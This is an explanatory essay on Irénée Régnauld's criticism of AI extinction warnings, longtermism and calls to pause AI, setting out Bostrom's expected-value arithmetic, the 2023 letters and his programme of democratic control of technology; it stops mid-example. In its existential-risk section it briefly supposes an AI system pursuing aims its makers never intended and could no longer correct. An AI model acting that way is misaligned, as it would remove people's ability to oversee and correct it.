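# Irénée Régnauld on AI existential risk, longtermism and the call for a pause

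## Irénée Régnauld and the debate he entered

Irénée Régnauld is a French essayist and sociologist who writes about the politics of digital technology. He wants citizens and workers to have a say in which technologies their society builds, and he directs much of his criticism at the companies and governments that leave them out. He also criticises other critics of AI, including people who fear that it could wipe out humanity and who call for a pause, meaning a temporary or conditional halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Their ideas come largely from philosophers at Oxford and American non-profit organisations, and reached a wide public in 2023.

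Régnauld's background is in technocriticism (*technocritique*), a French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices open to dispute rather than as neutral progress. In the introduction to his 2026 book *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique), he recalls the workers' struggles of early industrialisation and the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, whose activists attacked "electro-fascism" and "nucleocrats". He gives the example of protesters who camped in 1976 at Mépieu, in south-eastern France, near the site of the future Superphénix reactor. They demanded a real democratic debate on the project, much as Régnauld now demands one on AI. Several hundred riot police moved against the protesters, and four people ended up in hospital.

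### Career and books

Régnauld has run the blog *Mais où va le web ?* ("Where is the web going?") since 2014. In 2017 he co-founded Le Mouton Numérique ("The Digital Sheep"), a technocritical association, according to the biographical note for La Fabrique's *La sommation technologique*. He is a doctoral student at the EHESS, a Paris graduate school for the social sciences, and at INSA Rennes, an engineering school. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, a review of the new book, Guillaud (2026) describes him as a researcher who observes how software developers relate to AI.

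Régnauld's first book, *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technology everywhere, democracy nowhere", 2020), written with Yaël Benayoun, calls for everyone to have a say in technological choices. His second, *Une histoire de la conquête spatiale* (Régnauld and Saint-Martin, 2024), argues that the aims of space programmes were primarily military, from the rocket engineers of Nazi Germany onwards, and that today's space billionaires speculate on far-fetched schemes of cosmic expansion. His co-author on the second book, Arnaud Saint-Martin, is a sociologist of science and a member of parliament for the left-wing party La France insoumise, as Lefèvre (2026) notes in *La technologie n’est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*.

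The third book, *La sommation technologique*, came out on 11 September 2026. In it Régnauld surveys the authoritarian wing of French tech, criticises parts of technocriticism from within, and proposes democratic control of technical choices. A *sommation* is a summons or an ultimatum, and Régnauld opens with an example, the speech of 11 February 2025 in which the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that nothing should slow the technology down.

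### When he wrote about AI

AI came into his writing rather late. The best-known call for a pause appeared in March 2023, and Régnauld published nothing at all on his blog between 8 March and 12 September of that year. On 13 October he told his readers that he was starting a necessary catch-up on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, after some months spent on space. So his criticism did not begin as a reply to the pause letter in the weeks when everyone was replying to it. Over the following months Régnauld wrote mostly about law, regulation and other people's books:

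- 23 October 2023: the regulation of AI and the rival currents in that debate.
- 7 November 2023: *The Coming Wave*, in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argues that AI must be "contained".
- 5 December 2023: the mass of information, promises and stories about AI.
- 20 February 2024: the European Union's AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a political agreement the previous December.
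- 24 April 2024: the common habit of speaking of generative AI as technical progress.
- 17 May 2024: a critique of *Technopolitique*, Asma Mhalla's book on how technology turns people into soldiers.

In 2025 Régnauld turned to the predictions and the politics of the people who build AI, and took his views to the press:

- 11 June 2025: predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across the whole range of intellectual work. It has become a habit, he remarks, to announce it for tomorrow.
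- 16 September 2025: *Apocalypse Nerds*, a book by Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet on the "techno-fascists" and their rise to power.
- 15 November 2025: a post on his interview with Mélinée Le Priol of the daily *La Croix*, about AI as a political question.
- 18 November 2025: an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs*, written with Saint-Martin.

Interviews followed the 2026 book immediately. In *Un technofascisme à la française*, a video conversation of 12 September, Cervera-Marzal (2026) observes that Régnauld also settles some scores on the left. Lefèvre interviewed him for the weekly *Politis* on 17 September. Saliou's (2026) podcast of 23 September, *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, is about who takes part in French arguments about technology before the 2027 presidential election.

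Technocritics disagree about the result. Guillaud welcomes a book that rejects the simplifications of both the right and the left. Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) respond as historians in *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?*, returning to the foundations of technocritical thought and emphasizing the material side of technologies.

### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its capacity for a good future. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity might go extinct, stagnate for ever before reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a badly flawed form, or reach it and then fall into ruin. The definition therefore includes a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow,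 even if it killed no one, but excludes a war that killed a billion people if the survivors recovered.

Those who draw up the list include AI because a system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they never intended and could no longer correct. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such a system at about one in ten over the next hundred years. He offered this as a rough personal judgement, but it was the largest figure he gave for any single danger, well above those for nuclear war and climate change.

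Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill made the popular case for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that future people matter, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what we do now can change how their lives go, or whether they live at all. In a stronger version, which MacAskill developed with Hilary Greaves, the effects of our most important decisions on the far future outweigh their effects on the present. People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within twenty years has reason to prevent it because it would kill them and everyone they know.

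Effective altruism is a social movement that predates the word "longtermism". It took shape around Ord, MacAskill and others in Oxford from about 2009. Its members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how a given sum of money or a working life can do the most good. At first that mostly meant comparing charities by what they achieved per pound, which favoured measures such as mosquito nets against malaria. Some members then applied the same method to future generations and concluded that reducing existential risk would do even more good for the same money. Many effective altruists still work on global poverty or animal suffering, so the movement overlaps with longtermism but is not identical to it.

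Bostrom's paper contains the calculation that best shows how the reasoning gets from one to the other. He assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that it can sustain a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century, this gives

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

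10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is a hundred million lives, in expectation, from a change too small for anybody to notice. An action certain to save a million people today would be worth a hundredth as much. And 10¹⁶ is Bostrom's cautious figure. His larger ones assume that humanity settles other parts of the universe, or that minds run on computers, and they exceed it by many orders of magnitude. (Régnauld, as it happens, spent the months before he took up AI on a book about the people who sell such settlement.)

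The multiplication is correct, so any disagreement must be about its assumptions. One is that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a life cut short. Many philosophers deny this because they think an action must be good or bad *for* somebody, and people who will never exist cannot lose anything. They can still regard extinction as terrible because of the people it kills, but they would start the calculation from about eight billion lives, not 10¹⁶.

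Another assumption is that humanity, if it survives this century, will last for the rest of the billion years. David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of longtermism, challenged this assumption in 2023. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent in every future century, humanity could expect to last about a hundred more centuries instead of ten million. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹¹ lives, and lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth roughly a thousand of them. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million holds only if the present is an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk drops close to zero and stays there. Longtermists often do believe this, but it is a claim about history, and the arithmetic provides no evidence for it.

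Also, no one can measure a probability finely enough to know that an action lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ rather than raising it by the same amount.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

Two public appeals spread the worry about AI beyond these circles in the spring of 2023. People still confuse them, though they differ in their demands and signatories.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued in March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts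 would write shared safety rules. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, added that they did not want to halt AI development in general.

Some French accounts omitted that last point. A few months later, CyberCercle (2023), a French forum on digital security, summarised the letter as a call for a pause in AI research, especially on ChatGPT. Under the letter's proposal, researchers could have kept studying and improving existing systems, and ChatGPT could have stayed online. The signatories also raised concerns other than extinction. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, alongside the question about losing control of civilisation.

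On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the second appeal, a single sentence to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, deadline or other measure, which is partly why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it. None of the three had signed the March letter, which would have obliged them to stop training their next models. Criticism of company leaders who warn of extinction while building the technology therefore applies much better to the May statement than to the letter.

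Both texts contributed to a wider contest over how to govern AI. In a 2024 study of that contest, Ifri, a French international relations institute, suggests that those who tell stories about AI's risks gain partial control over the political debate. States, caught between these stories and their own technological ambitions, launch rival initiatives and struggle to converge.

### The pause returns in 2026

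Three years later, the demand for a pause returned with different supporters. On 4 September 2026, Puel (2026) informed French readers of the American senator's call for an immediate pause in *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l’IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »*. Sanders linked the pause to ownership, arguing that a handful of tech oligarchs should not hold humanity's future in their hands. People can thus support a pause because they oppose the companies' power, without accepting Bostrom's arithmetic. In the same weeks, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced models.

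Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, describes how this sounded to sceptics in France. They reply with what can be called the distraction claim, that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from present-day harms. The neglected subjects Noyon lists include the financial bubble, the deskilling of work, the concentration of wealth, the footprint of data centres and AI's place in the arms industry. He counts himself among the sceptics but admits to a doubt. He recalls that ten years ago people accused those who spoke of a "hothouse" planet of dramatising the climate at the expense of finer analysis, yet the possibility of tipping points has proved hard to dismiss.

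Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, reports a survey by the polling firm Public First for *Politico* in which 62.3 per cent of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the six Western countries surveyed, only Germany and Spain had clearly lower shares. Because "at least moderate" covers a wide range of answers, the figure is better evidence of how common the worry is than of how strong it is.

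Régnauld's book, published by La Fabrique, reached the shops a week after Sanders's appeal, but he had written at least the introduction earlier. The most recent source he cites in the introduction is a press investigation of 16 March 2026. When he objects there to people who see a moratorium as the only solution, he most likely has earlier campaigners in mind, not Sanders or the head of Anthropic.

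## His criticism of extinction warnings, longtermism and the pause

Régnauld objects to a moratorium on AI in half a sentence on the last page of his introduction, which La Fabrique has put online. There he explains why his second chapter will criticise his own side. Some technocritics, he writes, quietly hope for a break with industrial modernity as a whole. Others treat a halt or a moratorium as the only solution to AI, "without calling into question the capitalist order that programmes and finances it". He writes that he wants to find the blind spots in their thinking, not to discredit them, before those blind spots become strategic weaknesses or let reactionaries take over their criticism.

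The chapter "Troubles dans la technocritique" ("Trouble in technocriticism") runs to more than fifty pages. Guillaud's review discusses it under the heading "AntiTech: the moralist drift", which is blunter than Régnauld's own wording in the introduction. Régnauld names no organisation when he introduces the point. Pause IA, a French association that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, is an obvious candidate, but the description also fits teachers and ecologists who want AI stopped and have no interest in superintelligence. One answer came from circles close to his own, when Allier and Lapière-Bourrély published theirs in *Terrestres*, a journal of radical ecology.

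### What a pause would leave in place

Half a sentence is hardly an argument, but the rest of the introduction contains most of the material for one. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. Governments and companies that present themselves as rivals share an aim, which is to digitise everything at whatever cost.
2. The harm that AI does comes from that aim and from the people who pursue it.
3. A halt to the most powerful models leaves the aim in place, and leaves the same people in charge of the money.
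4. So a halt, with nothing added, leaves most of the harm in place.

The shared aim appears almost word for word in La Fabrique's text, as does the idea that these technologies speed up catastrophes instead of repairing a world in crisis. The claim about what a halt would leave untouched is an inference from the remark about capitalism, though the remark is hard to read any other way.

Régnauld's evidence for the shared aim is the Paris summit of February 2025. Vance attacked European regulation there, and observers described a clash of powers. Régnauld admits that it is a little too convenient to open a book on that scene. The day before, President Macron had announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for new data centres in France. The host and the guest both wanted more AI, quickly, and for Régnauld that agreement matters more than the quarrel. (He also places in the weeks before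 the summit an order by Donald Trump against AI laws in individual American states. Trump signed that one in December 2025; the order of January 2025 cleared away his predecessor's federal AI policies. The slip makes no difference to the argument.)

He finds the same enthusiasm in French domestic politics. In an April 2024 speech about bringing AI into public administration, Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times. Régnauld thinks Europeans are right to complain of American technological "colonisation", but that the complaint lets them imagine the problem comes from abroad.

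"Digitise everything" overstates what governments want. European law bans social scoring, for instance, and Régnauld cautions that the tech sector is not a single ideological bloc. But the argument also works with the weaker premise that most governments that could enforce a pause want AI to spread. Campaigners who ask them for a moratorium are asking them to act against their own policy.

If the laboratories had obeyed the letter of March 2023 and stopped training larger models for six months, they would have kept their data centres, their investors and the products they were already selling. Afterwards, the same boards would have decided what to build next, and they would still have needed to show a return.

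Régnauld reasons in much the same way about protests against single data centres, of which the campaign group Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("The cloud was under our feet") counted about fifteen in December 2025. He welcomes them but thinks they fall short unless protesters also attack the choices that make the buildings necessary. Computing is harder to target politically than an irrigation reservoir, which people can occupy, because it happens at many scattered sites.

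Régnauld makes a related argument against left-wing accelerationism, which is at the opposite extreme from a pause. In the 2010s, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote an "accelerationist" manifesto urging the left to take over the technology of capitalism and use it for other ends. Following the political scientist Maxime Ouellet, Régnauld replies that companies built this technology for profit and to control labour, so new owners would have to transform it rather than simply put it to a different use. He also sees no popular support for the project and observes that the far right has since taken over the term "accelerationist". By this reasoning, a takeover has the same defect as a pause, because both leave the machines as capital designed them.

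A pause alone changes the speed of technology but not its direction, and Régnauld was thinking about that distinction well before the 2026 book. When he returned to his blog in September 2023, he began with *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that social progress does not follow naturally from technical progress, but depends on who chooses the direction of innovation and for whose benefit.

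The objection applies to supporters of a pause who want only a halt and accept how the industry is owned, a smaller group than one might expect. The signatories of the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, audits and legal liability, so a halt was never their only solution, although they did not challenge ownership. The objection barely applies to Bernie Sanders, who ties his pause to the power of tech oligarchs. Régnauld also wants a society that can cut back some technologies and decline to digitise some activities, which will sometimes mean stopping things.

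The protesters he recalls from 1976 were fighting a single reactor, Superphénix. The French government decided in 1997 to close it, and France kept both its capitalism and the rest of its nuclear industry. Anyone who thought the reactor dangerous would still count the closure as a gain. So the argument, if it succeeds, shows that a pause is not enough, but it gives no reason to oppose one unless campaigning for a pause takes energy away from deeper change, which would need separate evidence.

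### Surveillance, war, labour and electricity

The whole reconstruction depends on the claim that the harm comes from people who are getting what they want from AI. Surveillance is the best evidence for this. Régnauld writes in La Fabrique's extract that immigration agents in the United States use facial recognition on their phones in the street every day. He adds that French police have similar tools and use them illegally, citing a March 2026 investigation by the news site Disclose. Facial recognition runs on systems far smaller than the models a pause would cover, so officers could keep using it however long the pause lasted.

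In a passage that Guillaud quotes, Régnauld describes an "ordinary fascisation of the state" and traces it to tendencies already at work: an administration with a culture of keeping files, growing police powers, harsher immigration law and the hounding of the poor. On this view, AI gives existing institutions better tools for what they were already doing. Régnauld does not think that the technology has fascism built into it.

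Régnauld discusses war more briefly, writing that strategists dream of automating it and that the Middle East is already their laboratory. He gives no figures or source for this in the introduction.

Régnauld writes that the industry exploits hundreds of millions of people, notably in the global South, to maintain AI systems, label training data and moderate social networks. He cites Antonio Casilli's *En attendant les robots* (2019), a study of the low-paid click work behind supposedly automatic machines. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 and 435 million people did online gig work of any kind, a total that includes designers, translators and programmers. Either Régnauld is counting very broadly or his number is too high. Nobody seriously disputes that such work exists or that much of it pays badly.

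For electricity he relies on an October 2025 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank that works on decarbonising the economy. It projects that European data centres will go from about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 165 and 200 in 2030, and between 290 and 369 in 2035. That is three to almost four times as much in twelve years, or growth of roughly 10 to 12 per cent a year. Their share of Europe's electricity would rise from about 2.5 per cent to nearly 7.5 per cent. (With the lower figure for 2035, this share implies that Europe's total consumption hardly changes. With the higher one, the total would have to grow by about a quarter.)

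Régnauld calls the projected increase in data centres' electricity use incompatible with climate targets. The figures alone do not establish that, because emissions depend on the source of the electricity. A data centre running on French nuclear power emits far less than one running on Polish coal, which is awkward for Régnauld because he recalls the anti-nuclear movement with sympathy. The projection also covers all data centres, including computing for video, banking and storage as well as AI. A halt to the largest models would slow the growth somewhat, but how much would depend on what the companies then did with the capacity.

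Régnauld's most precise piece of evidence is an electricity forecast for 2035, so it is also hard to describe him as someone who cares about the present and distrusts talk of the future.

### Why his case does not rest on AI being weak

Critics often argue that AI does not work. Régnauld borrows a distinction from the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury between "functionalist" criticism, which holds that a system is ineffective or that people will not accept it, and normative criticism, which starts from ideas of justice, autonomy and the good life. In his introduction for La Fabrique, Régnauld judges that part of the functionalist criticism is already obsolete.

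Régnauld's reason is that people are coming to depend on chatbots, not that chatbots have become reliable. He expects this dependence to last even if a financial bubble bursts. The French are among the most active users of generative AI in the world. At work, language models are already shifting tasks between people, speeding up the pace and changing who has power over whom. The objection that the models make mistakes may be correct, but it does not address this dependence or these changes at work.

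He finds an ally in Henrik Skaug Sætra, a scholar of the ethics and politics of technology who wrote the 2026 preprint *The Tyranny of the Stochastic Parrot*. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and describes a machine that recombines language statistically without understanding it. Sætra argues that critics who reduce language models to parrots lose sight of the models' real effects on society and delay the political response. He is criticizing how the phrase came to be used; the 2021 paper was itself largely about harms, including energy use and prejudice in the training data.

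Régnauld therefore gives up one of the most common replies to people who fear extinction, that they have fallen for the industry's advertising and that the systems are too weak to be dangerous. He agrees with them that AI is powerful and that critics who belittle it will be proved wrong. But he looks for that power in the employers, ministries and police forces that adopt AI, whereas pause campaigners worry about what a sufficiently capable system might do on its own. Better models do not damage his case, because a more capable system would be more useful to these institutions.

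### Extinction warnings

Régnauld does not discuss human extinction in the introduction. He does not make the distraction claim there either, although his list of harms overlaps a good deal with the lists of people who do.

His blog shows more clearly what bothers him about forecasts. On 11 June 2025 Régnauld joked that general intelligence was due tomorrow, then corrected this to six months, citing a chief executive. Nine days later he wrote that one innovation replaces another, and that the blockchain's promises of social emancipation had barely faded when new ones arrived. On 26 June he discussed a study of how history is used in making technological futures. All three posts treat prediction as something people do in companies and reports, with effects on everyone else. This is a reasonable way to approach a chief executive who is raising money, but it does not settle whether the prediction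 is true. A missed deadline is more likely to mean that the forecaster got the timing wrong than that the predicted event is impossible.

Régnauld had already encountered warnings about AI's dangers in Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote about in November 2023, putting Suleyman's word "contain" in quotation marks in his opening line. Suleyman describes AI and synthetic biology as a wave that states must contain but may be unable to. A technocritic could object that the metaphor hides the people who choose to develop these technologies, including Suleyman, who was running an AI company, Inflection, when the book appeared. In his 2026 introduction, Régnauld himself describes a political wave about to break on French shores, and he sets out to ask who is behind it and how they gained a foothold.

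One can construct from this the objection to extinction warnings that best fits his outlook. Régnauld is alarmed by the people who control AI now, while the warnings concern a future loss of human control. La Fabrique, in presenting the book, stresses that it is urgent to identify those in control and stop them from leading everyone into disaster. Even a correct warning could strengthen the people he wants to restrain, if governments respond by trusting a few laboratories to manage the danger on the ground that only they understand it.

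Likewise, the objection cannot show that the warning is false, since one can accept Régnauld's account of who holds power and still fear extinction. His account may even lend the warning some support. He describes governments and companies that push ahead regardless of the consequences, and it is under roughly these conditions that people who fear extinction expect somebody to build a system nobody can control.

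According to Guillaud, the media figures Régnauld portrays in his first chapter include Laurent Alexandre and the economist Olivier Babeau. Guillaud sums up the message of this milieu as a choice between adapting to technology and disappearing. Alexandre, a surgeon turned entrepreneur, spent years telling French audiences that AI would outclass the human brain and that the answer was to enhance the brain. Many people in France thus first heard about superhuman AI from a free-market advocate fixated on IQ, and technocritics may have taken later warnings from Oxford and California for more of the same. But Alexandre wants to speed up AI development, while the pause campaigners want to stop it, so an argument against him does not apply to them.

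### Longtermism and space settlement

Longtermism and space settlement do not appear in the introduction either. The material for connecting them is in Régnauld's earlier book on spaceflight. According to the subtitle he gives on his blog, the book is a history from Nazi rockets to the "astrocapitalists" of New Space, the industry's name for private spaceflight. The astrocapitalists are the entrepreneurs who hope to make their fortunes from it.

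The largest longtermist estimates of future lives assume that humanity settles other worlds. If Régnauld and Saint-Martin are right that the billionaires' plans for expansion are far-fetched, a philosopher who counts trillions of future settlers is basing a moral argument on a sales pitch. But this criticism doesn't affect Bostrom's cautious figure, which assumes only life on Earth. Régnauld does not connect space settlement to longtermism in the introduction to the 2026 book, so it is safer to treat this argument as one that others can draw from his work.

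Other critics have attacked longtermism directly. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group it with transhumanism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them all back to eugenics. Régnauld starts with the investors. One he describes, according to Guillaud, is Pierre Entremont, who promised to back founders with an IQ above 130 first and put money into Orasio, a company that wants to be the Palantir of intelligent video surveillance. A reader can object to that without having a view about future generations. Régnauld gives little space to longtermism, a philosophy from Oxford and California, perhaps also because he is impatient with Europeans who see the whole problem as American.

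Régnauld still cares about the distant future. In October 2023 he opened a post with a quotation warning that treating space as an unlimited resource creates serious long-term safety and sustainability problems. That December he wrote about three geologists, Justin Allen Holcomb, Rolfe David Mandel and Karl William Wegmann, who had just proposed that human activity has begun a new geological epoch on the Moon. These worries are about what people are already doing to places that will outlast them, and one can share them without estimating how many people will be born.

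## Democratic control of technology as his alternative

Régnauld objects that campaigners who want only a moratorium leave the same people in charge of what comes next. He has spent years asking who should be in charge instead. Lefèvre notes that Régnauld and Saint-Martin already called for more democratic control of technological choices in their history of spaceflight. Régnauld and Yaël Benayoun had made the argument earlier, in *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* (2020).

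### Arguing about whether to build at all

The fullest account of the contents of *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* is a review of the same name by Bortzmeyer (2020), a French internet engineer who liked about half of the book. Bortzmeyer agrees most readily with its attack on the slogan "on n'arrête pas le progrès" ("you can't stop progress"). The slogan takes progress out of politics by presenting it as inevitable, which leaves nothing to vote on. People who use it often add that France must catch up. Bortzmeyer points out that the two claims clash, because a country can fall behind only if progress can be stopped.

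Régnauld and Benayoun then turn to "ethical tech", using the example of advertising screens that collect data about passers-by. Critics and companies argued over whether this complied with privacy law, and so avoided the prior question of whether anyone should put up screens that use electricity to catch people's attention. A company could settle the privacy argument by collecting less data and still put up the screens.

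The philosopher Adeline Barbin makes the same point about food in *La démocratie des techniques* (2024). *To your machines, citizens!*, Deprez's review of the book, explains that European law requires companies to label genetically modified ingredients so that shoppers can choose, but does not let citizens decide whether such crops are a good idea. Barbin distinguishes this kind of consultation from technical democracy, in which citizens help set the goals of research and innovation from an early stage. Régnauld uses the term "démocratie technique" in the title of his own third chapter in 2026.

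In 2020 he and Benayoun favoured the citizens' conference, in which organisers bring together a group of people, sometimes by drawing lots, who study a subject and then give their view. The book closes with five accounts of citizens deliberating on technical matters.

In the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a well-known French case from the same period, people drawn by lot managed to reach a position on a technical subject but had no power to make the government follow it. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the 150 participants met over seven sessions, heard experts, worked in groups and voted on 149 proposals. One was a moratorium on 5G, the new mobile network standard, until the authorities had assessed its effects on health and the climate. That September, President Macron mocked those who wanted to wait, comparing them to the Amish, and the state began auctioning the frequencies two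 weeks later.

Bortzmeyer also objects that Régnauld and Benayoun want people to judge in advance whether a technology will favour authoritarian or democratic tendencies, when its consequences often surprise even its makers. A debate held before the internet spread, he argues, would probably not have predicted Facebook, which was in no way inherent in the internet of the 1980s. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: while a technology is young, society can still change it but doesn't know what it will do, and by the time everyone knows, changing it has become slow and expensive.

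The best reply in Régnauld's work came six years later in *La sommation technologique*, where he proposes a right to undo digitisation. People who can reverse a decision don't need to foresee everything before they make it. But this reply works only as long as reversal stays feasible, and Régnauld thinks that people's use of AI is almost completely locked in.

Bortzmeyer also objects that participants aren't required to know anything about the subject. He doesn't want to leave decisions to professionals, but he finds it absurd to poll the public on whether chloroquine cures Covid-19. He concedes that people drawn by lot have the chance to learn, which largely answers his objection for conferences, but less so for a referendum. Barbin answers that citizens should choose the aims and permitted methods of research and leave the results to scientists. That division suits questions such as whether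 a hospital should let software rank its patients. It suits the dispute over extinction less well, because people there disagree about a question of fact, which is how likely it is that someone will build a system nobody can control.

### The programme of 2026

In the introduction, which La Fabrique has put online, Régnauld's guiding hypothesis is that the future depends on democratic control of the design of technology. He demands that society reduce what it must and give whatever remains social purposes that people have openly deliberated. He warns that his answers will be imperfect and tentative, then names four means in a phrase each and devotes the third chapter to them. French institutions already contain weak versions of all four. These examples are not his, but they help to show what he would be asking for.

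He begins with unions, through which the workers who must use a system would decide on it and could refuse a tool or a particular use of it, such as software that sets the pace of work. French employers with at least fifty staff must already consult the works council before they introduce a new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun using them before the consultation ended. The council only gives an opinion, however, so it can delay a system but not block it. German works councils have more power, because an employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to install technology that can monitor staff.

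Régnauld names translators, designers and teachers as the professions most active against AI. Many translators and designers are freelancers, and no works council represents them.

Bortzmeyer would question whether this belongs in a book about technology. He complained in 2020 that Régnauld and Benayoun grouped very different movements together, and that Amazon warehouse workers who protest about their conditions are simply fighting exploitation. He is right that the grievance is old. But when software assigns and times their tasks, workers can hardly bargain over their conditions without bargaining over the software.

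The second means is to have public services and local authorities prepare the discussion of uses and needs. Régnauld's verb, *instruire*, is the one French officials use for preparing a file before a decision. A town would find out what its residents need from computing before hearing a supplier's view, and elected councillors could then refuse to buy or host a system. Their powers are limited, however, because a mayor must normally grant a building permit to a project that complies with the planning rules. French governments have also sought to treat the largest data centres as projects of major national interest, a status that moves planning decisions from the town hall to the state.

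It is less clear who would decide when to use the right not to digitise, or to "de-digitise", some activities. If the right belongs to individuals, a pensioner could refuse to file a form online and insist on being served in person. France's highest administrative court went some way towards this in 2022, when it ruled that the state may require foreigners to apply for residence permits online but must offer another route to those who cannot manage it. If the right is collective, the staff and users of a school or a benefits office could take a whole activity back to paper. Régnauld writes of "activities", which suggests the collective version, the one that would hurt suppliers.

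The last means is to socialise, under democratic control, infrastructure that society cannot leave to the market or to authoritarian state bodies. The reference to authoritarian state bodies rules out plain nationalisation. Paris's water company is a possible model. The city took it back from private operators in 2010, and its board includes councillors, staff and users' associations. A similar board for a data centre could refuse a customer, or put a hospital's needs before an advertiser's.

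These means give people several opportunities to refuse a technology, but they may not use them. The French already use generative AI heavily, and a fair deliberation might end with a request for more of it. His formula includes both a procedure and an expected result, reduction, but the procedure may not produce that result. Barbin offers a partial reply, since for her democracy also includes values, such as equality and the search for a good life, that citizens can use to judge a technology. Somebody would then have to decide when a popular decision had violated those values, and it is hard to see who could do so other than the citizens who made it.

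### Between acceleration and refusal

Régnauld rejects left accelerationism, but he takes seriously one question from its manifesto, whether the left can be content with small, temporary spaces outside capitalism. He replies that direct action can work, citing a 2024 report by the group Terres de Luttes on a decade of local victories against large polluting projects, but he thinks the fight remains unequal. His fourth means also brings him closer to the accelerationists than his criticism suggests, since they too wanted to free infrastructure from the profit motive. But Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to use every advance that capitalism had made possible, whereas Régnauld would give up some of them and redesign others.

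Others, at the opposite extreme, hope for a complete break with industrial modernity. Cervera-Marzal, introducing his interview with Régnauld, calls total refusal powerless and socially unacceptable, and adds that a reactionary ecology has turned on women and queer people, whom it accuses of complicity with technology. Régnauld raises a more practical concern in the introduction, that people may depend in daily life on the technologies the left wants to abandon. La Fabrique, presenting the book, says it is vain to think that one could simply jump off the train.

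Régnauld is not a moderate, and he is more critical of the people who own machines than of the machines themselves. *La course à l'abîme* (2026), a reader's enthusiastic review on AgoraVox, quotes him as wanting to "dismantle the structures of economic and political power" behind digitisation.

Régnauld finds resigned acceptance in some town halls, including green ones. He notes that Bordeaux's ecologist city government supported an enormous data centre project on the ground that this is the world we live in. The example is awkward for him because these were elected local politicians, and local authorities are among the bodies he wants to rely on.

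Régnauld takes the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s as a precedent. He opened a September 2025 blog post with its slogan, "Nuclear power? No thanks!", and in the book he cites Philippe Roqueplo's *Penser la technique* (1981), whose subtitle calls for a "concrete democracy". He argues that governments then, as now, presented a technical programme as beyond discussion, and that opponents responded by demanding a debate. He also argues that supposedly immaterial computing depends, as older systems did, on mines, badly treated workers and other people's land.

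French history supports him on the first point. Pierre Messmer's government launched the great expansion of nuclear power in 1974 without a vote in parliament. Local resistance sometimes won, as at Plogoff in Brittany, where the state gave up a planned power station in 1981. This history also shows why he asks for more than public ownership, since EDF, which built the reactors, had belonged to the state since 1946.

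The comparison fits less well in another respect. The protesters of 1976 faced one state, one company and a reactor at a fixed site, and a single government could cancel the project, whereas nobody in France has that power over AI. Democratic control also may not suit every technology. A viewer commenting on Cervera-Marzal's interview insisted that nuclear power is intrinsically fascist because it requires secrecy and heavy security and leaves decisions to a small circle of experts. If the viewer is right about even some technologies, the only democratic decision left is to refuse them.

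### An illustration: a proposed data centre

The following case is invented, to show how Régnauld's criteria might work in practice. A company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre outside a French city. Running at full load, it would use

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh a year,

or about 0.9 per cent of what all European data centres consumed in 2023. The company has promised 70 megawatts to an American AI developer and will rent the other 30 to hospitals, public archives and local businesses.

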